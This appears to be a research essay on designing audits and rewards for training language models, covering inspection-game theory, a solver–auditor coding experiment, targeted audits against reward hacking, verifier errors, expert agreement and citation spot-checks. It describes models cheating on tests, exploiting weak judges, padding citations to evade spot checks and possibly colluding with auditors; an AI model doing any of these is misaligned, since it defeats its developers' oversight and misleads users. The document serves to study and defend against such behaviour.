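In the simplest version, the solver either behaves well or misbehaves, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer. It receives a reward of r_A if the auditor doesn't inspect the answer or finds it good, and r_M if the auditor finds it bad. Misbehaving also brings an extra gain, Ω (omega), which is any reward the rest of training gives to bad answers.

A solver that behaves well therefore always gets r_A. One that misbehaves gets Ω plus either r_A or r_M, depending on whether the auditor looks. The difference is the solver's margin:

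solver's margin = p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

Here p_audit is the probability of an inspection. When the margin is positive, training favours good behaviour.

The auditor earns r_catch for finding a bad answer, loses r_fp for a false alarm (inspecting a good one) and pays r_audit for every inspection. If a share p_align of the answers are good, its margin is:

auditor's margin = (1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit

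When this is positive, training favours more inspection.

In equilibrium, both margins are zero, so neither model can gain by changing its behaviour. Solving for the two rates gives:

- p_audit = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M)
- p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose r_A is 1, r_M is −1 and Ω is 0.5, and the auditor gains 1 per catch, loses 0.2 per inspection and loses 0.5 per false alarm. The auditor then inspects 25% of answers, and about 53% of all answers are good.

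Both models have to randomize, which makes this a mixed equilibrium. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in inspection games in general, whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would want to switch. If every answer were good, the auditor would stop inspecting. The solver would then start misbehaving, the auditor would resume inspecting, and the solver would behave well again.

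### How a heavier penalty can backfire

If the developer changes r_M from −1 to −4 while the auditor still inspects 25% of the answers, misbehaving is no longer worthwhile for the solver. The solver improves, but the auditor then finds fewer bad answers, and inspecting lowers its reward on average. It cuts back until it inspects only 10% of the answers and misbehaving becomes worthwhile again. The share of good answers returns to 53% because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

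The table changes one payoff at a time. The last column assumes that the auditor chooses answers at random.

| Payoffs | Answers inspected | Good answers | Bad answers that escape, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 25% | 53% | 35% |
| Penalty of −4 instead of −1 | 10% | 53% | 42% |
| Catch worth 2 instead of 1 | 25% | 72% | 21% |
| Inspection costs 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 25% | 60% | 30% |
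| No charge for false alarms | 25% | 80% | 15% |

The heavier penalty reduces inspections but lets more bad answers through. To get better answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the general principle that the incentives of criminals and inspectors each affect only the other side's behaviour.

This assumes that both sides reach the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates cycled around the equilibrium without settling there. In smaller ones, chance eventually ended the cycle, leaving either no criminals or only criminals. The crime-free outcome was more likely when penalties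 were either heavy or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they were moderate. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. Two language models also learn gradually, though not by imitation within a population, so a penalty might affect where they end up even if it doesn't change the equilibrium.

Experiments with people partly support the theory. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced a laboratory design to test whether harsher punishment reduces inspections and leaves crime unchanged. According to Agarwal and colleagues, such experiments find fewer inspections, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, attribute this response to people's limited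 ability to reason strategically.

### When a heavier penalty does help

If the developer fixes the audit rate, the auditor can't respond to better behaviour by auditing less. At a fixed rate of 25%, changing r_M from −1 to −4 raises the solver's margin from 0 to 0.75, as in ordinary deterrence. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) similarly finds that, when the number of inspections is limited, an inspector who can commit to the equilibrium strategy gets legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. A developer can commit by letting a random number generator choose which answers to audit.

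The argument also fails if the auditor's reward doesn't depend on how many errors the solver makes. Rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough to remove that dependence, because an auditor that approves everything still collects most of the reward when most answers are good. Planting errors works better, because it guarantees there is something to find. Agarwal and colleagues credit the idea to the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. If catching an error is worth 10 and the other values stay the same, inspecting at random is worthwhile whenever more than about 7% of the answers are bad. A developer could plant that many even if the solver never misbehaved.

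Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose a solver that is trying to behave well still gets 10% of its answers wrong, and an accurate judge settles every inspection. If a catch is worth more than 6.5, the auditor always does better by inspecting. It then inspects everything and the solver always tries to behave well, but the developer has to pay for every inspection.

### A controller that keeps changing the rewards

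Developers want mostly good answers and few inspections. Fixed rewards can put the equilibrium close to that point, for example by combining a large reward for catches with a heavy penalty for the solver. But the equilibrium is generally not stable, so training may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a controller, a program that adjusts the rewards as the models learn in order to maximize how much the developer values the results. This value is measured separately from the models' own rewards.

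In the programming experiments, the solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. The developer's valuation gives 1 point for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong one that it catches and 0.1 for an abstention. It deducts 0.3 for a false alarm and 1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses. A program that is cut off at the length limit counts as 0.

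The controller chooses among eight sets of rewards, or profiles. One profile pays the solver 0.55 for abstaining instead of the default 0.1. Another raises the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and penalizes it for staying silent about a bug. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The controller estimates each profile's value from past rounds, giving recent rounds more weight. It adds random variation to each estimate, with more variation for profiles it has tried less, and picks the highest. This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps uncertain options in play.
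2. The solver trains for 75 steps with the chosen rewards while the auditor stays unchanged.
3. The solver writes new programs, and the auditor trains on them for 75 steps with the same rewards.
4. Both models work on problems kept out of training, and the developer's valuation gives the results a score.
5. The controller uses that score to update its estimate for the profile, and the next round starts from the newly trained models.

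The rewards have to stay the same long enough for the models to adapt, or the score is a poor measure of the profile. In a comparison with about the same total training, 40 longer rounds worked better than the usual 80, and 160 shorter rounds worked worse.

### The coding results

Agarwal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters, for both roles. They trained it on 3,609 problems, about 90% of them from the APPS collection, and tested it on 200 others with eight attempts at each. They also tested some of the trained models on 400 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

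The paper compares the controller with three baselines. Solver-only training had no auditor and rewarded the solver with 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else. Fixed-binary training gave the solver the same rewards and also trained an auditor with rewards of 0 and 1. Fixed-default training kept the controller's default profile throughout. The table shows the hallucination rate, which the paper defines as the share of all outputs that were wrong programs. Abstentions don't count as wrong.

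| Training | Validation problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Solver only | 62.2% | – |
| Fixed-binary | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Fixed-default | 59.8% | – |
| Controller | 28.6% | 56.8% |
| Solver only, with 0.1 for abstaining | 1.0% | 0% |

The reported 52% reduction is relative to fixed-default training, measured on the validation problems. The 32% reduction is relative to fixed-binary training, measured on LiveCodeBench. Hazan's *alignment as equilibrium design* (2026), a blog post about the work, gives 32% as the validation result, which doesn't match the paper. Each method had only one training run.

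Most of the improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the controller's solver to answer every validation problem, it failed on 58%, not much better than the starting model. But it abstained mostly on problems it would have failed. When forced to answer the problems where it would have abstained, it failed on 86% of those in the validation set and 99% of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, so abstaining on the contest problems lost very few correct programs.

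This is useful, but the solver was still far from reliable. The fixed-binary model can have solved at most 16% of the LiveCodeBench problems, and the controller's model solved fewer, so more than three-quarters of the programs it submitted must have been wrong.

On LiveCodeBench, the controller's model also scored lower on the developer's valuation than the starting, solver-only and fixed-binary models. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent abstentions on an unfamiliar mix of problems. The valuation is partly responsible, because it gives 0.5 for a caught error and only 0.1 for an abstention. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of a solver's errors, the solver scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when it is certain to be wrong.

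### Whether changing the rewards made the difference

The baselines gave the solver little reason to abstain. In solver-only and fixed-binary training, a guess could never earn less than an abstention, and the auditor's findings had no effect on the solver's reward. The default profile penalized caught errors, but it gave a reward of 0.1 for an uncaught error, the same as for abstaining. Once the auditor stopped flagging errors, a guess could not earn less than an abstention under this profile either.

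By round 46 of the fixed-default run, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the predicted conflict, in which inspecting stops being worthwhile as the solver improves. But about 60% of the solver's outputs on the validation problems were still wrong, so the auditor had plenty to catch, though correct programs may have been more common on the training problems. Another possible explanation is the default rewards. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for staying silent about a bug. An auditor that wasn't good at writing tests could do best by staying silent, however many bugs there were.

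It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. In 80 rounds, it chose each profile between 8 and 11 times, which is close to taking turns, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Averaged over the run, an abstention earned about 0.17 and an uncaught error about 0.02, so the solver had a reason to abstain even when the auditor was likely to miss the error. A fixed profile with those averages, or profiles picked at random, might have worked just as well, but the paper reports neither comparison.

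A commenter on Hazan's post suggested testing the theory more directly by training until the solver performs well, then freezing the rewards and continuing to train. If performance got worse with the rewards frozen but not with the controller still changing them, that would be good evidence that changing the rewards keeps the game away from a bad equilibrium.

### Abstention without an auditor

The last row of the results table comes from a separate run in which only the solver trained. It had the same rewards as the solver-only baseline, except that abstaining earned 0.1. By the end, the solver abstained on 97.5% of its validation attempts and solved 1.5%. On LiveCodeBench, it abstained on all 400 problems. It had the lowest hallucination rate of all, so that rate means little without the number of problems solved.

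The reward seems too small to have this effect. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 10%, and the starting model must have done better than that on many problems. One possible cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of a reward just as it cancels the size of a penalty. If seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and the other is an abstention, the abstention gets the same advantage that a correct program would have gotten. On problems that the model rarely solves, the small reward for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a large one, and the model can start to abstain on problems that it could solve.

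This run also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, though adding one might not have prevented the collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that the penalty developers use in practice protects less against this kind of collapse than the simplified version in some theoretical analyses.

The run doesn't prove that an auditor is necessary to prevent collapse. The obvious alternative is to train the solver alone and penalize wrong programs, with the penalty set to give the desired confidence threshold. This would have been easy because tests were available for every program, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report trying it.

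### What happens without reliable tests

In the theory, an uninspected bad answer earns the solver as much as a good one, plus Ω. In the experiments, the developer's tests checked every program whether or not the auditor flagged it, and a correct program usually earned much more than an uncaught error, so the solver would have had a reason to write correct programs even without an auditor. The tests also determined the auditor's rewards and the scores that guided the controller. The experiments therefore show how two models can learn together when the truth is known, but not whether an auditor can compensate when it is unknown.

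Hazan acknowledges that assuming a correct way to resolve disputes is a simplification. One commenter on the post objected that many training methods already work well under that assumption, and that the hard question is how to get good behaviour when no one can check it. Even tests can miss a bug, and then the program counts as correct and the auditor gets no credit for exposing the bug.

Agarwal and colleagues extend the theory to a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of bad answers but also 20% of good ones. Misbehaving then raises the solver's chance of a penalty in each inspection by only 60 percentage points, instead of 100 with a perfect judge. With the original rewards, the audit rate needed to deter misbehavior rises from 25% to about 42%. If the judge rejected good and bad answers equally often, no audit rate would deter it.

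They also propose a way to use an expensive judge sparingly. The auditor screens every answer and sends the suspicious ones to the judge. The judge also reviews a random sample of the rest, and neither model is told which answers were sampled. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both models can receive a penalty, so the auditor can't avoid penalties simply by flagging nothing.

The random reviews guarantee a minimum chance of detection, but the penalty still has to be large enough. If the auditor flags nothing and the judge reviews 5% of the answers, the gap between r_A and r_M must be more than 10 when Ω is 0.5. Applying such a large penalty so rarely brings back the noise that made rare, severe fines ineffective for Wang and colleagues. To estimate the system's overall performance, the developer also has to count each of these reviews 20 times, which makes the estimate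 less precise. The proposal has not yet been tested in training.

### Errors that both models share

Two models trained from the same starting point may misunderstand a problem in the same way. Suppose a task asks how many days a booking covers, including the last day. If both models leave out the last day, the solver's program will pass the auditor's test. In the experiments, the developer's tests could expose the mistake, but a judge that made the same mistake would approve the program.

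Errors that the auditor shares with the solver can matter more than the auditor's average accuracy suggests. If 20% of the solver's answers are wrong and the auditor independently misses 30% of those, 6% of all answers are undetected errors. If the auditor instead shares half of the solver's errors and misses all of those, plus 30% of the rest, the share rises to 13%.

Joint training could make this worse. The solver does better when its errors get past the auditor, so training favours the kinds of error that the auditor misses. The auditor can learn to find them only if someone else recognises them as errors. Otherwise the two models may agree more and more often without either getting better. This can happen without deliberate collusion, though collusion is also possible, and Hazan's post assumes that it doesn't occur.

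Agarwal and colleagues offer limited evidence that their two models did not simply adapt to each other. They paired solvers from eight stages of the controller's run with auditors from the same stages. On the developer's valuation, the final solver averaged 0.242 across all the auditors, compared with 0.049 for the initial solver, so its improvement did not depend on one auditor. The auditors improved early but not after round 22. In another run, a three-billion-parameter auditor also worked reasonably well.

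However, all of these auditors came from the same model family, and the developer's tests corrected both models throughout. Researchers could look for shared errors by adding an auditor from an unrelated family and comparing which of the solver's mistakes each auditor misses.

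## Experts, stronger models or later outcomes as the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues could correct both their models with tests that determined whether a program worked. Most questions have no such tests, so the audit depends on a judgement that may be wrong. A developer can ask human experts, use a stronger verifier than the one that produces the ordinary reward, or wait to see whether the answer turns out to be right. These options differ in cost, delay and error rate, and in how easily the trained model can influence the verdict.

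### What wrong verdicts do to training

An auditor can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors in automatic verifiers. When the errors are random, the strength of the training signal depends on one number:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

*J* is the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If *J* is above zero, the model learns, though more slowly than from a perfect verifier. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is below zero, training makes the model worse.

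Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model's accuracy in competition mathematics still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. When a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Using a perfect checker at every tenth training step was enough when the flaw only stalled learning, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

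False rejections are usually milder errors than false acceptances, which do more harm at equal *J*. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these used an unexpected language, format or notation. Correcting such errors raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. False rejections may not be milder when audits carry heavy penalties, because they then punish good answers severely and could teach the model to avoid subjects that the auditor often misjudges.

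### Checking where cheating pays most

The experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* show how to allocate a limited number of checks by a strong verifier. The verifier is a program that the researchers treat as reliable. They could have run it on every answer, but they limited its use to imitate a verifier that takes more resources to run.

In the LeetCode task, a four-billion-parameter model writes programs. It can cheat by defining its own test function, which the ordinary grader runs, while the strong verifier runs the real tests. In Countdown-Code, a three-billion-parameter model combines given numbers to reach a target. It can cheat by changing the target in its own file, but the strong verifier checks the answer against the original problem. Training lasted 40 steps and started from models that cheated in about a quarter of their answers.

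The method counts how many answers in each GRPO group passed the ordinary check. It then audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked about a third of all passing answers in LeetCode or 28% in Countdown-Code. A passing answer gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass, so catching a cheat in those groups removes the most advantage. In a group of 16 with no malformed answers, a single passing answer has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 1.68 each if four pass and 0.56 each if twelve pass.

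A caught cheat also has to score lower than an ordinary failure. In LeetCode, a passing program gets a reward of 3.5 and a failing one gets 0.5. If all the passing programs in a group are cheats and the audit cuts their reward to 0.5, every program has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers instead set the reward for a caught cheat to −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. This reverses the sign of every advantage in such a group.

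Making the penalty much heavier adds little, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and a large fine inflates that number too. In a group of *K* answers, no advantage can fall below −(*K* − 1) ÷ √*K*, which is −2.47 for a group of eight. (The study uses the sample standard deviation, so this limit is slightly closer to zero than in the earlier examples.)

Suppose four of eight Countdown-Code answers are cheats and the other four fail. If an audit catches one cheat and cuts its reward to −5.94, that answer's advantage is −2.42. Even an unlimited penalty would lower that advantage only to −2.47. The three uncaught cheats each have an advantage of +0.59, so training still makes them more probable. If the audit covers the whole group, a milder reward of −0.8 for each cheat gives all four an advantage of −0.94.

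The table shows the share of LeetCode answers in the last ten steps that involved cheating, for three runs with different random seeds. Without audits, the share was 53.4% in a single run.

| Audit method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.16% |
| Groups in random order | 36.33% | 51.68% | 45.00% |
| Single answers at random | 45.62% | 49.92% | 55.78% |
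| Every passing answer, cheats score 0.5 | 21.09% | 1.37% | 8.36% |
| Every passing answer, cheats score −2.5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The methods in the top three rows had the same penalty and the same audit budget, set as a share of passing answers. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes took about half as many checks as either random method, because fewer answers passed as cheating disappeared.

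In LeetCode, targeted and random audits led to about the same accuracy on new problems, since many programs that defined their own tests would have passed the real ones anyway. In Countdown-Code, the model trained with targeted audits solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems than the model trained with random-order audits. Cheating ended at 0.08% with targeting and 50.1% with random order. The researchers ran the random-order comparison with one seed.

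The researchers also tried auditing random groups and scaling up the corrections so that the average update would match that of a full audit. In LeetCode, this suppressed cheating in two of three seeds and left it at 3.4% in the third, with no detectable loss of accuracy compared with targeting. In Countdown-Code, it cut cheating to about 2% or less, but accuracy on new problems in the three seeds was 8.0, 11.5 and 10.0 points lower than with targeting. A full audit stayed within about two points of targeting, so the average update doesn't explain the loss. The researchers attribute it to the randomness of the corrections and the way the method allocated its audits. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor results of rare, severe fines.

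Targeting also needs a minimum budget. In LeetCode, checking 20% of passing answers brought cheating below 0.3% in both seeds, while checking 10% left it at 40.2% and 45.0%. In another run, the 10% budget worked when the researchers multiplied the changes in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1. They multiplied after dividing by the standard deviation, so the limit on advantages no longer applied.

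### When the stronger verifier is a model

Most model verifiers make more mistakes than these programs and tend to accept too much. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model checking competition mathematics accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, giving a *J* of about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, giving a *J* of about 0.90.

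Where no such rules exist, a judge often scores an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. One weak judge marked 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science as met. A panel of leading models decided which criteria were unmet, so these figures don't show how often the judge would disagree with doctors or scientists. The votes on such a panel also aren't fully independent. By one estimate, nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

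The trained model can exploit these weaknesses. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of a colon. When researchers trained a model with a judge that was easily swayed by stock openings, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, the share of newly credited medical criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. A strong judge showed no such trend, but strong judges can also be fooled. Models trained with reasoning judges have produced answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used to evaluate them.

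Stronger verifiers need not slow training much if they check only some answers. One method runs a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This made each training step 6% longer and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

### How often experts agree

Clinicians agree fairly well on whether a patient's record supports a claim. In *VeriFact* (2025), two clinicians gave the same verdict on 88.5% of individual claims in model-written summaries and 84.7% of whole sentences. A model-based system matched the clinicians' reference labels on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences.

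This doesn't show that the system judges better than a clinician. The system's figures come from comparing it with reference labels, while the clinicians' come from comparing two individuals, either of whom may be wrong. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 94% of the time and err independently, they agree only about 89% of the time.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compares a jury of ten models and a single physician with the same standard, the majority verdict of seven physicians on whether a summary contained particular facts. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The jury scored 0.81 and the physician 0.67, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. For summaries from another system, the difference was only 0.02.

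Quotations give auditors a more concrete task. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judge rated how well 70 quotations supported clinical claims. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 88.6% to 91.4%.

Models may be worse at spotting omissions than at judging accuracy. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist on the accuracy of 89.5% of answers about eye health, while a junior doctor agreed on 83.8%. On completeness, the model agreed on 73.3% and the junior doctor on 79.5%.

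Individual experts also vary widely. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three levels of cardiovascular risk. Their weighted kappas against an agreed standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. This task differs from checking evidence, but the range is a reason not to rely on a single untested expert.

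Law leaves more room for disagreement. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators with training in French law judged whether a court had implicitly applied an article of the law. They agreed in only 66.6% of cases (kappa 0.33), and 339 cases remained in dispute. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested model judges on whether selected passages supported the outcome of a human rights case. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly no more than fair, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for reliable estimates.

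Experts agree more when the errors are clearer. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three experts in US case law mostly agreed on whether a cited case supported a legal claim. However, all three rated only ten citations from each of two datasets, and the researchers had made the bad citations by altering good ones. Model judges did well at marking law exams in *LEXam* (2025). The researchers compared a group of model judges with each of three experts in turn, and the group came closer than the expert to the other two experts' average on 68 to 74% of answers.

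A developer could penalize the model only when two experts independently reject an answer. If one expert's rejection were enough, then in a field like French law, where experts may disagree, the model would learn to satisfy whichever expert happened to review its work.

### Rewards after the consequences are known

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how well it will serve them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can earn good ratings by making that guess too optimistic. They propose collecting ratings once the rater knows what happened.

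Waiting for real consequences is slow and can harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences instead. A language model predicted what would happen after a customer followed a shopping assistant's advice. It didn't see the conversation, so the assistant couldn't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. In the main experiments, the same language model then rated the assistant in the customer's place, given both the conversation and the predicted outcome.

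The researchers tested the trained assistants with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

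| Assistant's training | Rating at first, out of 5 | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The assistants made similar first impressions but led to very different outcomes. The shop is a favourable case for hindsight ratings, though, because a single fact determines whether a purchase was good. Also, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so hindsight ratings could miss an assistant that talked customers out of good purchases.

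Forecasts can be scored against real outcomes without a rater. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on synthetic questions. The model read news from before the outcome, gave a probability and was penalized by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. On 1,265 new questions, the average squared error was 0.215 for the starting model, 0.190 for the trained model with seven forecasts combined per question, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market itself. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

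Dividing by the standard deviation caused trouble here too. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 90% while the rest say 100%. The 90% forecasts have a lower average error, 0.09 compared with 0.10, because the 100% forecasts have a very large error when the event doesn't happen. After the division, the half with the lower error gets an advantage of +1 and the other half gets −1, whether or not the event happens. The 100% forecasts therefore get the +1 nine times out of ten. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of Turtel and colleagues' forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability range. Without the division, only 7.9% were.

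### Delay, luck and missing outcomes

Turtel and colleagues used questions with known outcomes, so they did not have to wait for results. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained three small models on live forecasts. Each evening, a model researched 500 questions about events due the next day. The system stored the model's work, looked up the outcomes a day later and applied the rewards. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

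Even with a delay of one day, the researchers discarded an average of 35.65% of questions because they had no usable outcome on time. This could bias the remaining sample toward some kinds of event. For career advice or the treatment of a chronic illness, the delay could be years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of an answer's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes how a lucky guess can earn a reward while a well-supported forecast loses one. Suppose one model correctly gives events a 70% chance and another always says 50%. The second model scores better on 30% of the questions, and the first model's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding one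 outcome can also encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes it.

Advice is harder still to judge by outcomes, because the outcome also depends on what the person does with it. A patient may recover despite bad advice or get worse after good advice. A developer could randomly assign different models to similar users and compare the average outcomes, which can show which model gives better advice but not which individual answers deserved the reward.

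### What 100 hours of expert time can buy

| Source of the verdict | Cost | Delay | Typical errors | How the trained model can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | High for every check | Hours to weeks | Disagreement on borderline cases | Persuasive writing |
| A thorough program | Low once it exists | Seconds | Anything its tests leave out | Exploiting gaps in the tests |
| A stronger model | Computing time | Seconds to minutes | Accepting wrong answers | Wording that triggers acceptance |
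| Later outcomes | Low with public records, high with follow-up | Days to years | Luck and missing data | Changing what people do |

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and experts audit a random 2% of them, spending 30 minutes on each. That is 200 audits and 100 hours of work. Suppose also that 10% of the outputs are wrong, and that the experts reject 90% of the wrong outputs they audit and 5% of the right ones.

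The sample would contain about 20 wrong outputs and 180 right ones. The experts would reject 18 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones, so a third of the fines would be for right outputs, even though *J* is 0.85. Getting second opinions on rejected outputs would largely fix this. In the same 100 hours, experts could audit 176 outputs and review the roughly 24 rejections again. If their mistakes are independent, the developer would then fine about 14 wrong outputs and, on average, fewer than one right one.

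That is still very little to train on. Each LeetCode run in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* produced 10,240 answers, almost the same number as in this example. Targeted audits of a third of the passing answers used 1,314 to 1,385 checks, which would take experts at least 650 hours. The smaller budget that worked in both seeds would still take them about 400 hours.

The 200 audits are more useful for measuring how often the model is wrong. If 20 of them reveal errors, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If none do, up to about 1.5% of the 10,000 outputs, or 150, could still be wrong.

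A stronger model could also direct the experts to suspicious outputs. Suppose it screens 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 1,700 outputs, of which 800 are wrong. If experts audited 150 of these and 50 of the unflagged outputs, they would see about 72 wrong outputs, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 200.

But the 50 unflagged outputs would include only about one of the 200 errors the screening model had missed. If the trained model found a new way to evade the screen, the experts might not notice for a long time. A developer who worries more about new forms of evasion than about familiar errors should spend more of the 100 hours on unflagged outputs.

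## Spot checks of cited sources

When an answer cites its sources, an auditor can check it one citation at a time. A program can do some of this work on every citation, but the rest requires someone to read the source.

### Four checks at rising cost

Suppose an answer claims that a drug halves the risk of stroke, and quotes a report of a clinical trial.

| Check | What the auditor does | Where it can run | What may still be wrong |
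|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up the report's title, authors and identifier | Every citation | The report may be about another drug |
| Quotation | Searches the report for the quoted words | Every citation with accessible text | The words may not support the claim |
| Support | Compares the claim with the quoted passage | Every citation if a model judges, a sample if people do | The next paragraph may limit the result to men over 70 |
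| Fairness | Reads enough of the report to see whether the passage represents it | Audits only | Other trials may have found no effect |

Checking that a cited source exists is easiest when a model may cite only documents it has retrieved, because a program can compare each reference with the search log. A reference from memory is harder to check, since a database may omit a real work or list it slightly differently. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) compares the fields of a reference with a database record, combines the similarities into one score and labels the reference verified, partial or likely hallucinated. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong year or venue as a slip, but a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication.

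Human readers often don't check cited sources. According to *Hallucination Detector*, the company GPTZero found 100 invented references in more than 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had approved each paper.

Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, and even experts sometimes disagree. A developer can still have a model check every citation for support and use people to measure how often the model is wrong. Checking whether the cited passage was selected fairly takes longest, because the auditor has to read beyond it.

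### How many citations to check

If one of an answer's 20 citations is bad, an auditor who checks 3 at random finds it 15% of the time, and one who checks 10 finds it half the time. More generally, if *b* of *N* citations are bad, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

1 − C(*N* − *b*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* citations from *N*.

| Bad citations out of 20 | Found with 3 checks | Found with 10 checks |
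|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 98% |

At four minutes per check, 3 checks take 12 minutes and 10 take 40. If one of the 20 citations is bad, the auditor must check 19 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Spot checks therefore reveal more about a model than about any one answer. Suppose a model writes 100 such answers, each with one bad citation. An auditor who checks three citations per answer would spend 20 hours and find about 15 bad ones, enough to estimate the 5% error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But the auditor would still pass about 85 of the 100 flawed answers.

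A model can also add harmless citations to make a fixed number of checks less likely to find a bad one. If one of 20 citations is bad, 3 random checks have a 15% chance of finding it. Adding 20 good citations lowers that chance to 7.5%. The auditor can prevent this by checking a fixed share of the citations, or by checking more of the ones that the answer's conclusion depends on.

### Penalizing one claim or the whole answer

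When a citation fails a check, the developer can penalize that claim alone or the entire answer. Suppose each of the 20 citations earns 1 point unless it fails a check, and the auditor checks 3 at random. Each citation then has a 15% chance of being checked, so a fine on a single bad claim has to exceed about 5.7 points to deter it. If a failed check instead forfeits all 20 points, a bad citation gains 1 point but loses an average of 3, so the developer needs no extra fine.

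However, voiding an entire answer over one rejected citation magnifies the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor wrongly rejects 5% of good citations, checking all 20 citations in an answer would void 64% of flawless answers, and checking only 3 would still void 14%. Also, once an answer is almost certain to fail, another bad citation barely lowers its expected reward.

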